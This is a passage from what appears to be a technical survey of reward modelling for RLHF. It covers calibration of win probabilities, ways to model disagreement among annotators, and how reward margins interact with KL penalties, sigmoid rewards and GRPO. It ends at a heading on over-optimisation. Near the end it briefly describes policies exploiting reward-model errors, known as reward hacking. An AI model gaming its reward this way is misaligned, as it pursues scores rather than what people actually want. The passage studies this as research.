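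The choice of reward also mattered. With a logarithmic reward, which corresponds to the log loss used for reward models, the judges trained on single votes had a higher ECE than the supervised judges on both base models. Their squared gap was slightly smaller on Gemma and slightly larger on Qwen. Li and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic reward's heavy penalties for confident errors made reinforcement learning unstable.

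These results only partly carry over to scalar reward models. The judges didn't have to give each response a single score, so they could learn agreement rates that no set of scores would reproduce. The simulated raters may also disagree in more predictable ways than people do, because their personas give explicit reasons for their preferences. On human data, Li and colleagues tested the judges' agreement with the majority of three experts and their predictions of the overall win rate between two models. They didn't test whether the judges' probabilities matched human vote shares on individual pairs.

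A comparison for reward models would be simpler to interpret, because the log loss works with both kinds of label. Researchers could train the same model for the same number of steps on 50,000 human votes, with either one vote on each of 50,000 pairs or ten votes on each of 5,000. Until someone runs that test, single votes on many pairs are the better default for training a scalar reward model. Repeated votes are more useful for training a model with a second output that can learn how much people disagree.

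## Should the model predict the spread of opinion as well as a score?

A single score can show how much people like a response on average, but not how much they disagree about it. Some researchers have therefore trained reward models to predict a variance or a full distribution of ratings, and others have trained several reward models to represent different tastes. On human votes, models that predict a spread were better than single-score models at identifying pairs of responses that people disagreed about, with little or no loss of accuracy. There is less evidence that predicting a spread makes the win probabilities more accurate.

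### Indifference and division

Suppose two responses to a prompt are nearly identical, so people who have to choose pick each one half of the time. Two responses to another prompt are very different, and half of the population strongly prefers each. The correct win probability is 50% in both cases, so a single-score model should give the two responses in each pair equal scores. But it hardly matters which of the near-identical responses a policy gives, while either choice in the second case leaves half of the users with a response they dislike.

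A mean-and-variance model treats the score of a response as something that varies from person to person. It gives each response a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and assumes that a person prefers A if their own score for A is higher. If the two scores vary independently, their difference has mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B², so

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

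where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed models of this kind in the 1920s. The Bradley–Terry model has the same structure, but with noise of a different shape and a fixed size.

Suppose the scores for A and B are independent and normally distributed, and A's mean is 1 point higher. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.71, their difference has a standard deviation of 1 and A's win probability is Φ(1), or 84%. If each has a standard deviation of 2.83, their difference has a standard deviation of 4 and the win probability is Φ(0.25), or 60%. A Bradley–Terry model can represent the wider spread only by shrinking its margin from 1.67 to 0.40, and a smaller difference in quality could produce the same change.

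When the two means are equal, however, the formula gives 50% whatever the variances are. Votes that record only the winner therefore don't show whether people were indifferent or divided about that pair. To show which, the labels have to include more information, such as ties or the strength of each preference.

### Learning from ties and strong preferences

*Diverging Preferences* describes a reward model that predicts both the mean and the variance of scores. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction between a person's scores for the two responses counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The predicted means and variances imply a probability for each label, and training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these probabilities and the annotators' labels.

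The table shows what the bands imply for two pairs with equal means.

| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Significant preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 13% | 25% | 62% |

Indifference produces mostly ties, and division produces mostly significant preferences on both sides, so the labels can now teach the model which is which.

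One person's scores for two similar responses tend to be similar, so the difference between the scores varies less. To account for this during training, the researchers set the variance of the difference to σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. The correlation ρ is the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1 that they tune on separate pairs. They leave ρ out when they evaluate the model. Because ρ is never negative, the model cannot directly represent opposed tastes. If people who love the long answer tend to dislike the short one, the true correlation is negative and the difference varies more than the formula allows.

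To find contested pairs, the researchers computed |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), with λ tuned on 500 development pairs. Low values indicate disagreement. They also trained a classifier on HelpSteer2 to predict the probability that an annotator would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. They measured divisiveness by multiplying the probabilities of a 1 and a 5, so the result is large only if both ratings are likely.

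| Model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| One predicted rating, every rating | – | – | 67.5% | 0.48 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, with ties and strengths | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
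| Probability of each rating | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

On MultiPref, the mean-and-variance model raised the AUROC for contested pairs from 0.46 to 0.62, with practically the same accuracy as the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels. The HelpSteer2 results help explain why. The model that predicts a single rating and the classifier both learned from individual ratings, but only the classifier identified contested pairs better than chance. Training on individual ratings was not enough without an output that could represent their spread. The classifier's accuracy was about 2 points lower, but with 500 test pairs that difference could easily be chance.

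The version trained only on winners follows a method by Siththaranjan and colleagues. It ignores ties and preference strength, and it treats the two scores as independent. Its accuracy on MultiPref was barely better than guessing, so its weak AUROC could come from a general failure to learn rather than from the missing labels.

An AUROC of 0.62 is still low for sorting individual pairs. About 11% of MultiPref pairs are contested in this sense. If the measure of disagreement follows bell curves of equal width for contested and uncontested pairs, flagging the fifth of all pairs that score highest on it would identify just under a third of the contested ones, and only about 17% of the flagged pairs would be contested. The study also didn't measure the calibration of the new models' win probabilities.

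The researchers used the classifier to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades responses to real user requests. They averaged the divisiveness of five leading models' responses to each prompt, which should make the signal more reliable, and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages. In 21 of them, some models complied with the request and others refused, and in 8 the request was ambiguous. The grader preferred the complying response in all 21 cases. To judge how well the classifier selected these prompts, we would need the same counts for 50 random ones.

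### The identification problem

If the training data records only winners, many combinations of means and variances fit it equally well. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that adding a constant to all means leaves every win probability the same, as does multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number. Ordinary reward models have only the first ambiguity.

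When annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, the multiplier can even differ between prompts. A model could triple the means and standard deviations for every response about politics without changing its loss. Comparing variances across prompts is then meaningless, except to the extent that the network gives similar prompts similar scales because it processes them similarly.

The variances of responses to a single prompt can also be ambiguous. In the population described earlier, 60% of people always prefer the longer answer and 40% always prefer the shorter one, so the longer answer wins 60% of the votes in every pair. Both sets of values below reproduce these rates to within a fraction of a percentage point.

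| Answer | First fit: mean | First fit: standard deviation | Second fit: mean | Second fit: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2.570 | 0.1 | 2.570 | 10 |
| Medium | 2.534 | 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.1 |
| Short | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.1 |

Only the short answer is divisive in the first fit, and only the long one is in the second. Both fits are wrong, since the two camps disagree equally about the two answers. A single-score model couldn't match the three rates, so the extra flexibility improves the win probabilities here, but the variances can't be interpreted.

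The fixed bands in *Diverging Preferences* determine the scale of the means and standard deviations, because doubling them all would change the predicted share of ties. Adding the same constant to every mean would still leave the predictions unchanged.

### Anchors

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* adds labels for individual responses. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If a share q₁ of judgements put the response above the low threshold and a share q₂ put it above the high one, then

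σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)) and μ = τ₁ + σ · Φ⁻¹(q₁).

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. A response that exceeds the low threshold in 84% of judgements and the high one in 50% has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If the percentages are 98% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 1. One threshold wouldn't be enough, because a single percentage can't determine both the mean and the standard deviation.

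The derivation assumes that the labels reflect the same variation between people as the votes do, but the experiments don't meet this assumption. The researchers scored each response once, with either the Skywork reward model or a DeepSeek language model as a judge, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. Each response therefore has one fixed pair of labels, however much people disagree about it. If the network could predict these labels perfectly, the anchor loss would push the variance towards zero even for a divisive response. The variance the network learns from the anchors reflects how hard the judge's score is to predict, which needn't be related to human disagreement.

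In a simulation in the same paper, the votes and anchor labels were drawn from the same distributions, and the method recovered both the means and the standard deviations. For the real datasets, the researchers trained on vote shares and added the anchor loss with a weight of 0.1. MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 contain human votes, while the votes in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models. The researchers discarded pairs with an exactly even split, which removed some of the most contested pairs along with the complete ties.

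The table compares a Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares with two mean-and-variance models, one without anchors and one with anchors from Skywork. Unlike RewardBench, PPE Preference consists of human choices between chatbot responses, so its Brier score comes closer to measuring how well a model predicts human agreement.

| Training data and model size | RewardBench accuracy: Bradley–Terry | No anchors | Anchors | PPE Brier score: Bradley–Terry | No anchors | Anchors |
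|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 0.248 | 0.246 | 0.247 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 0.241 | 0.263 | 0.241 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 0.276 | 0.275 | 0.254 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 0.262 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 0.234 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 0.248 | 0.247 | 0.230 |

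Predicting a variance without anchors made little consistent difference. Adding the anchors usually helped, but the Brier scores stayed close to 0.25, which a model would get by predicting 50% for every pair. One of the 1-billion-parameter models with anchors scored slightly worse than 0.25.

The anchors also gave the model information that the other two did not have. Skywork's accuracy on RewardBench is 93.1%, so much of the improvement may come from learning to imitate a stronger reward model. A fairer test would give a Bradley–Terry model the same labels as an additional training signal. Imitation is a less convincing explanation for the lower Brier scores on human choices, because Skywork's score there is 0.252. Skywork ranks responses well, but its probabilities are no better than always predicting 50%, so the student model must have learned its better-scaled probabilities from another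 source, presumably the vote shares.

### Predicting a probability for each rating

A normal distribution has one peak, so it describes a response that half of people love and half hate rather badly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* instead has a language model rate a response from 1 to 9, and reads off the probability that it assigns to each digit. The probability that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's:

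P(A preferred to B) = Σ_s p_A(s) · Σ_{t<s} p_B(t).

If response A is equally likely to get a 1 or a 9 and response B always gets a 5, each wins half of the time. If both always get a 5, they always tie. Both responses average 5 in each case, so the difference appears in the distributions of ratings but not in a single score.

Training may not produce such distributions. The loss is −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected), and ties don't count towards that probability. Two identical responses must get identical distributions, and their chance of a tie is lowest when all nine ratings are equally likely. Training on such pairs therefore pushes the model towards this even spread, as if people were deeply divided. The paper suggests that wide or two-peaked distributions can capture disagreement among annotators, but its main experiments don't compare the distributions with people's votes.

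A second version also labels each response as bad, normal or good, and trains the model to put most of the probability on ratings 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 respectively. This gives the ratings a meaning that doesn't depend on the prompt. In the RewardBench test mentioned earlier, which concerns correctness rather than agreement, the ECE was 26.7% for the baseline, 10.6% for the model trained on preferences alone, and 5.2% with the quality labels. The baseline was Qwen2.5-32B, a general language model, so the comparison doesn't show that the new model is better calibrated than a Bradley–Terry model. In a separate test, replacing the new loss with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same base model lowered accuracy by only 1 to 2 points.

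### A small electorate of reward functions

Halpern and colleagues represent disagreement with several reward functions, each of which has consistent preferences of its own. Function j has a weight α_j, and the weights add up to 1. The predicted agreement rate for a pair is the total weight of the functions that score A higher:

p̂(A, B) = Σ_j α_j · 1[r_j(A) > r_j(B)].

The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared gap between p̂ and the true agreement rate is at most ε. Each function casts an all-or-nothing vote, so the size of its margins is irrelevant. (Researchers also use ensembles to measure model uncertainty, but there the members are repeated attempts to learn the same preferences.)

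An ensemble can reproduce patterns of preference that a single score cannot. In the length example, combining a function that picks the longer answer, with a weight of 0.6, and one that picks the shorter answer, with a weight of 0.4, gives exactly 60% for all three pairs. Three functions with equal weights can reproduce the earlier cycle of preferences among A, B and C.

If every annotator's preferences correspond to some reward function, an ensemble with one function per annotator is perfectly calibrated but far too large. Halpern and colleagues prove that about 1/ε functions are enough to keep the average squared gap between predicted and actual agreement rates within ε, however many annotators or prompts there are. If we draw k annotators at random and weight them equally, the expected squared gap on a pair with agreement rate q is q(1 − q)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one draw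 must do as well as the average, so some set of 25 functions has an average squared gap of at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many functions.

The theorem guarantees that a small ensemble exists but gives no method for finding it. Finding a perfectly calibrated one is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known agreement rates, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. Another theorem limits the weight of outliers, functions that disagree with people unusually often, but the limit is weak when people often disagree with each other. For example, if even the best function disagrees with 26% of votes and ε is 0.001, one version of the bound guarantees only that functions that disagree with more than 91% of votes hold at most half of the weight.

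Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one model at a time. They train the first reward model on vote shares with a squared-error loss, then train the next on the remaining error, which is the vote share minus the ensemble's prediction. After adding each model, they refit all the weights. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A and the first model votes for A. The ensemble predicts 100%, so the remaining error is −0.3, and the loss trains the second model to vote for B. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 then match the votes. Training can stop when the error on held-out pairs no longer falls.

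The experiment used eight models per dataset, all trained from Llama-3-8B, on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and a set of Reddit summaries. Two to four models together were enough to beat the lowest squared error possible for a single all-or-nothing voter, and the improvement tapered off at around six. The models also ranked responses differently from one another, most clearly on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and PersonalLLM.

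That benchmark is easy to beat, however. On a pair with a 70% agreement rate, an all-or-nothing voter has a squared error of at least 0.09, while a Bradley–Terry model that gives the pair 75% has an error of 0.0025. The experiment shows that a few voters represent disagreement better than one voter does. It does not show that they predict agreement rates better than the win probabilities implied by one ordinary reward model trained on the same vote shares, though testing this would need no new data.

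### Costs and uses

| Approach | Labels needed | Reward models to train | Output for each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | Ties and strengths, or anchor labels | One, with an extra output | An average and a spread |
| Probability of each rating | Preferences, ideally with ratings or quality labels | One | Nine probabilities (five for HelpSteer2) |
| Weighted ensemble | Vote shares | Several, typically two to six | One score per reward function |

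Predicting the spread of opinion lets a developer train a policy to avoid responses that many people would dislike. One method replaces the mean with a low quantile of the predicted distribution. Suppose response A has a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while response B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A has the higher mean, but its 10th percentile is −0.56, compared with 0.36 for B. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* tested this method by generating several responses to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest quantile. Using lower quantiles led to better responses, as judged by another reward model rather than by people.

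With this use, the identification problem can change which answer is rewarded. In the length example, both fits came from the same votes, but the 10th percentile is highest for the long answer under the first fit and for the medium answer under the second. A developer should therefore check the predicted variances against repeated human votes before using them in a reward.

An ensemble lets the developer train a separate policy for each reward function. Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use these policies: show users several answers or a combined one, pick the policy that matches a user's stated preference, or choose a policy at random according to its weight. Random choice keeps the mix of answers representative but doesn't match answers to people. If 60% of users want long answers and 40% want short ones, random choice gives 52% of users the kind they prefer, while always giving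 the long answer satisfies 60%. Asking users which kind they want could satisfy nearly everyone.

The ensemble's extra compute is therefore easiest to justify if users can choose between the policies. For a developer who will train only one policy and wants to find contested prompts, a single model with a predicted spread needs less compute and has more direct support from human votes.

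## Does policy training need calibrated margins?

Policy training often doesn't need calibrated margins. If all margins are too large by the same factor, the error either has no effect or has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from its starting model. A developer can undo that by raising β, the penalty's weight. Errors that vary between prompts are harder to correct. Some methods also convert scores into probabilities before training, and with these methods even a uniform error changes the policy. The table shows the effect of doubling a reward model's margins on every prompt or only on some.

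| How the developer uses the scores | Margins double on every prompt | Margins double on some prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of n responses | No effect | No effect |
| Train with a KL penalty | Same as halving β | Policy changes |
| Train the policy to match the split of preferences | Policy changes | Policy changes |
| Put the scores through a sigmoid, then train with a KL penalty | Policy changes | Policy changes |
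| Standardise the scores for each prompt, then train with a KL penalty | No effect | No effect |

### When only the order matters

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's answers without changing the model. The developer generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. Suppose a model writes response A half the time and response B the other half, and A scores higher. With n = 4, the developer keeps A 94% of the time, whether the margin implies that 51% of people prefer A or that 99% do.

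*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that reward models in general need only order consistency, meaning they rank any two responses in the same order as the true scores would. Such a model can give the wrong win probabilities, but its scores are an increasing function of the true scores, and the paper says this transformation won't affect the result of optimisation. The paper therefore proposes training an ordinary classifier to predict, from a response alone, whether it won its comparison, and using the classifier's log-odds as the score.

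The paper covers more than 12,000 experimental setups, all with best-of-n sampling, because reinforcement learning would have required a separate policy for each one. The tests are therefore limited to a method that uses only the order of the rewards. The paper also proves that a reward model will mostly order responses correctly if its agreement with annotators is above 85%. The reward models tested on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 had agreement well below that, so the guarantee doesn't cover data with that much disagreement.

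### How margins combine with the KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the size of the margins matters as well as their order. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' response probabilities. The best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z, and substitute this into the objective. The objective becomes β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*), which is largest when π equals π*. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, state the two assumptions behind this result: the policy can represent any set of probabilities, and training finds the optimum.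 Real training runs may stop well short of it.

Z cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) · e^(m/β).

Training multiplies the starting odds of response A over response B by e^(m/β), where m is the margin. If the starting model writes both responses equally often, a margin of 1 with β = 0.5 produces odds of 7.4 to 1, so the policy writes A 88% of the time.

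The formula contains the margin only as m/β, so dividing all margins by a temperature T has the same effect as multiplying β by T. For example, majority votes of three people inflate margins by a factor of about 1.5. Multiplying β by 1.5 would give roughly the policy that individual votes would have produced. A developer who tries several values of β and keeps the one that produces the best responses corrects a uniform scaling error without measuring it.

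This equivalence also means that comparing reward models at the same β can be misleading. The reward model with larger margins moves the policy further from the starting model, so a difference in policy quality may reflect only the difference in scale. Comparing policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model avoids this problem.

### Errors that β can't correct

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B on one prompt, and 95% prefer C to D on another. The starting model writes the two responses to each prompt equally often. The correct margins are 0.41 and 2.94, but the reward model gives both pairs a margin of 1.5. The table shows how often the trained policy writes the response most people prefer.

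| β | Contested pair, correct margin | Clear pair, correct margin | Either pair, margin of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 99.7% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 98% | about 100% | about 100% |

With equal margins, the policy favors A and C equally at every β. Raising β to weaken the preference on the contested pair also weakens it on the clear one.

Equal margins do less harm than they appear to if the aim is to please as many people as possible. At β = 0.5, the policy trained on correct margins gives a random person their preferred response 74.3% of the time, averaged over the two prompts. The policy trained on equal margins does so 74.9% of the time, because it writes A more often and most people prefer A. But it has moved further from the starting model. If we lower β to 0.21 for the correct margins, so that both policies have the same average KL divergence from the starting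 model, the policy trained on correct margins gives the preferred response 76.2% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the one trained on equal margins.

With correct margins, the policy therefore gains more from a limited distance from the starting model, because it uses less of that distance on the contested pair. The advantage disappears as β approaches zero, because both policies then always write the majority's favourite and reach 77.5%. This assumes that the reward model ranks the responses correctly. If an inflated margin favours the wrong response, the policy strongly favours the minority's choice.

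Real reward models seem to have scales that vary by prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 of the starting model's responses to each of ten prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data and compared each score with the response's rank among the 100. The relationship differed from prompt to prompt. *InfAlign* calls this miscalibration, but it measures calibration against rank rather than human choices. A reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly could still be miscalibrated by this measure, for instance on a prompt where most responses are about equally good.

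### Correct margins don't protect minority preferences

A policy can ignore a minority even if every margin is correct. In the table above, a 60% preference becomes a 98% choice at β = 0.1. A 51% preference becomes a 60% choice at β = 0.1 and a 98% choice at β = 0.01. Such small values are common in experiments. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 0.01 and 0.1, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) used 0.001.

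Even with correct margins, the training objective can produce a policy that doesn't match the split of people's preferences. The average reward is highest when the policy always gives the top-scoring response, and the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the starting model. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, but the starting model writes A only 10% of the time and B the other 90%. With the correct margin and a KL penalty weight of β = 1, the trained policy writes A 14% of the time.

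In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the policy practically never gives a response that many people prefer. To look for it, they generated two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities under the starting model, Llama-2-7B. One response was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's win probabilities were much more evenly spread.

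They suspect that length is partly responsible, because each additional word lowers the probability of the exact text. If so, the evidence for collapse is weaker than it seems. A long answer can be phrased in far more ways than a short one, so any particular long text can be extremely improbable even if the model usually writes long answers. One of their examples, a request to suggest a drink, would allow a better test. A researcher could count how often the policy recommends coffee or tea, in any wording, and compare that with people's preferences.

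### Matching the split of preferences

Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, in which the policy writes each response y with probability e^(r(y)) divided by the sum of e^r over all possible responses. If A and B are the only possible responses and 60% of people prefer A, the policy writes A 60% of the time.

To find a penalty that leads to this policy, they write down the condition for an optimum and substitute the desired probabilities. This gives a differential equation for the penalty. Apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, its only solution turns the objective into the average of

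r(y) − ln π(y).

The second term rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses. It has the same effect as the ordinary KL penalty with β = 1 and a starting model that gives every possible text the same probability.

Preference matching needs calibrated margins more than any other method here, because the policy copies the implied win probabilities and there is no β to tune. If 70% of annotators prefer response A but training on majority labels leads the reward model to predict 78%, the policy writes A 78% of the time. Xiao and colleagues suggest using β as a calibration parameter by replacing r with r/β. At β = 0.1, this multiplies every margin by ten, which would help only if the reward model were severely underconfident.

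Proponents of matching a policy's response probabilities to people's preferences want it only for prompts without a single correct answer. Even for those prompts, matching satisfies fewer people than always giving the majority's favourite response, as does choosing among several policies at random.

The method also failed in its pure form. OPT-1.3B, a small language model, produced text with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary KL penalty (higher perplexity means less predictable text). This happened because gibberish texts far outnumber good ones. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are roughly 10^47 ten-token texts, and nearly all are gibberish. Even if each gibberish text scored 50 points below a single good answer, together they would outweigh it by a factor of about 10^25.

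Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the new penalty only where the starting model's probability exceeded a threshold, and used the KL penalty elsewhere. They measured success by the divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for two responses and the reward model's win probabilities. This divergence fell by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

Both policies were still far from matching. Llama's divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57, which is still higher than the 1.20 of a policy that always writes B when 70% of people prefer A. Llama's average response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and the entropy of its output fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the new penalty is meant to encourage diversity.

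### Rewards that go through a sigmoid

Bai and colleagues used the raw score as the reward, although they saw no good reason to. One problem is that log-odds keep rising when there is little left to improve. Suppose 99% of people prefer response A to a decent reference answer, and 99.9% prefer response B to the same answer. With the raw score and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of B relative to A by about 10, although few people would notice the difference.

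Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, avoid this by first defining what training should achieve. They call a response good if a person would prefer it to the reference answer, which by the Bradley–Terry formula has probability σ(r − r_ref). If the policy should multiply each response's starting probability by its probability of being good, then the formula for the best policy, with β = 1, requires the reward to be

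ln σ(r − r_ref).

In the example, training then multiplies the relative odds by 1.01 instead of 10. Fu and colleagues use σ(r − r_ref) without the logarithm. If the reward model is calibrated, the average of this reward estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses to the reference.

The scale of the margins matters with either reward. If a reward model makes every margin twice its correct value, the difference between the raw scores of any two responses also doubles, so doubling β restores the original policy. The table shows how the difference between the transformed rewards of two responses changes.

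| Share of people who prefer each response to the reference | Log-sigmoid, correct margins | Log-sigmoid, doubled margins | Sigmoid, correct margins | Sigmoid, doubled margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 1.10 | 2.54 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 70% and 90% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Some reward differences grow and others shrink, so no single β restores the original policy. With a sigmoid, doubling the margins concentrates the incentive on responses about as good as the reference. A developer who uses either reward has a reason to fit a temperature before training the policy.

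Scale also matters when developers add the scores of several reward models. Wang and colleagues compare two responses by their probabilities of beating the reference on helpfulness and harmlessness. One response has a 90% probability on each, and the other has 45% and 99%. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but the log-sigmoid rewards favour the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. If one of the two reward models were overconfident, its margins would dominate the raw sum. Changing β wouldn't help, because β applies to the whole sum.

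In experiments with a small PaLM 2 policy and Anthropic's data, the log-sigmoid reward produced higher win rates than the raw score at every KL divergence from the starting model, according to two evaluator models. It also reduced shortcuts such as telling users to consult a therapist or a lawyer. As expected, subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference, because a constant for each prompt cancels. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference score made the results worse. A raw score has no fixed zero point, so the curve flattens at an arbitrary level on each prompt.

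Fu and colleagues compared the sigmoid reward with several alternatives. They trained Gemma2-2B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and had DeepSeek-V3 compare its responses with the starting model's. The table gives some of the win rates, adjusted for response length.

| Reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
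| Score rescaled linearly to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

The linear rescaling does nearly as well as the sigmoid without treating scores as probabilities. It divides the scores by their range, which has much the same effect as raising β. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 with the raw score also improved the win rate. Most of the sigmoid's advantage over the raw score may therefore come from limiting how far the policy moves, which doesn't require calibrated margins.

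### Standardising rewards for each prompt

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, scores several responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains four copies of A and four of B, the standardised rewards are 1 for A and −1 for B whether A leads by 0.41 or 2.94.

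Standardising scores within a group removes the difference between a contested pair and a clear one before the policy can learn from it. Only the relative sizes of the gaps within the group matter, so temperature scaling has no effect. It doesn't even change the relative strength of the KL penalty, provided that the developer adds the penalty after standardising. If eight responses are almost equally good and their scores differ by hundredths of a point, standardising puts those differences on the same scale as real differences in quality. A calibrated reward model would rate such pairs close to 50%, but the policy would still receive a strong signal.

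Some versions of GRPO subtract the average score but don't divide by the standard deviation. Scores then keep their scale, and β again determines how strongly the policy responds to a margin. Agnihotri and Kapoor used such a version so that calibrated rewards would keep their meaning.

Fu and colleagues found that their sigmoid reward helped less under GRPO than under PPO. They suggest that much of its benefit comes from stabilising the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future rewards and that GRPO does not use.

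### Does better calibration produce a better policy?

Agnihotri and Kapoor of FuturixAI directly compared a better-calibrated reward with a worse-calibrated one, although for mathematics rather than human preferences. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to solve problems, using a judge's probability that the final answer was correct as the reward. They built two judges on the same 27-billion-parameter model and corrected the probabilities of both with a logistic curve fitted to the same 1,024 labelled answers.

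| Reward | ECE on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on test problems after training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 72.2% |
| Random reward | – | 72.8% |
| Worse-calibrated judge | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| Better-calibrated judge | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Check against the correct answer | – | 76.9% |

Halving the calibration error had no clear effect on the policy. The difference between the two judges was 1.3 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 3.1), with one training run each. Even a clear difference wouldn't have shown that calibration was the cause, because the better-calibrated judge also ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often. In 57% of the groups, the eight answers were all correct or all wrong, which limited what the policy could learn from either judge.

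In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the starting model usually failed. The better-calibrated judge gave the policy's answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. Test accuracy reached 74.1% with this judge, compared with 75.3% when the reward came from checking the answers. They attribute the shortfall to overconfidence, though the difference is within the noise.

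But training subtracts the group's average reward, so overrating every answer to a problem by the same amount has no effect. The gap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers does matter. The reward in this experiment included partial credit for correct steps and averaged 0.73 for correct answers and 0.41 for wrong ones. That narrow gap is a more likely cause than the inflated average.

The spread of a reward model's scores can matter as much as their accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) trained policies on reward models that differed in accuracy and in how much their scores varied across the policy's own responses. A separate reward model defined the true reward. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward.

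A policy learns from differences between the scores of its responses, so it learns slowly from a reward model that gives them similar scores, even an accurate one. Calibration can therefore slow learning, because the correct margins on contested pairs are small. A higher learning rate can compensate if all margins are small, but it also speeds up learning on the clear pairs. In the experiment on suspect labels described earlier, flipping the labels pushed the win probabilities to extremes, yet GPT-4 judged the resulting answers to be better.

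None of these experiments varied calibration while keeping the ranking of responses fixed. A researcher could do this by taking a well-calibrated reward model and multiplying its scores by a different random positive factor for each prompt. This would preserve the rankings, and therefore accuracy, but the margins would have errors that no single β could correct. The researcher could then train policies on the original and altered scores and compare them at the same KL divergence to measure how much these errors harm the policy.

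## Do the probabilities hold up under optimisation, and can uncertainty estimates help?

A reward model can be well calibrated on held-out pairs and still greatly overstate how much people will like the responses of a policy trained against it. Training pushes the policy towards responses with high scores, including some that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. Developers can reduce the problem by training several reward models and penalising responses on which their scores differ, but this doesn't catch errors that all the models share.

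### Why held-out calibration doesn't carry over

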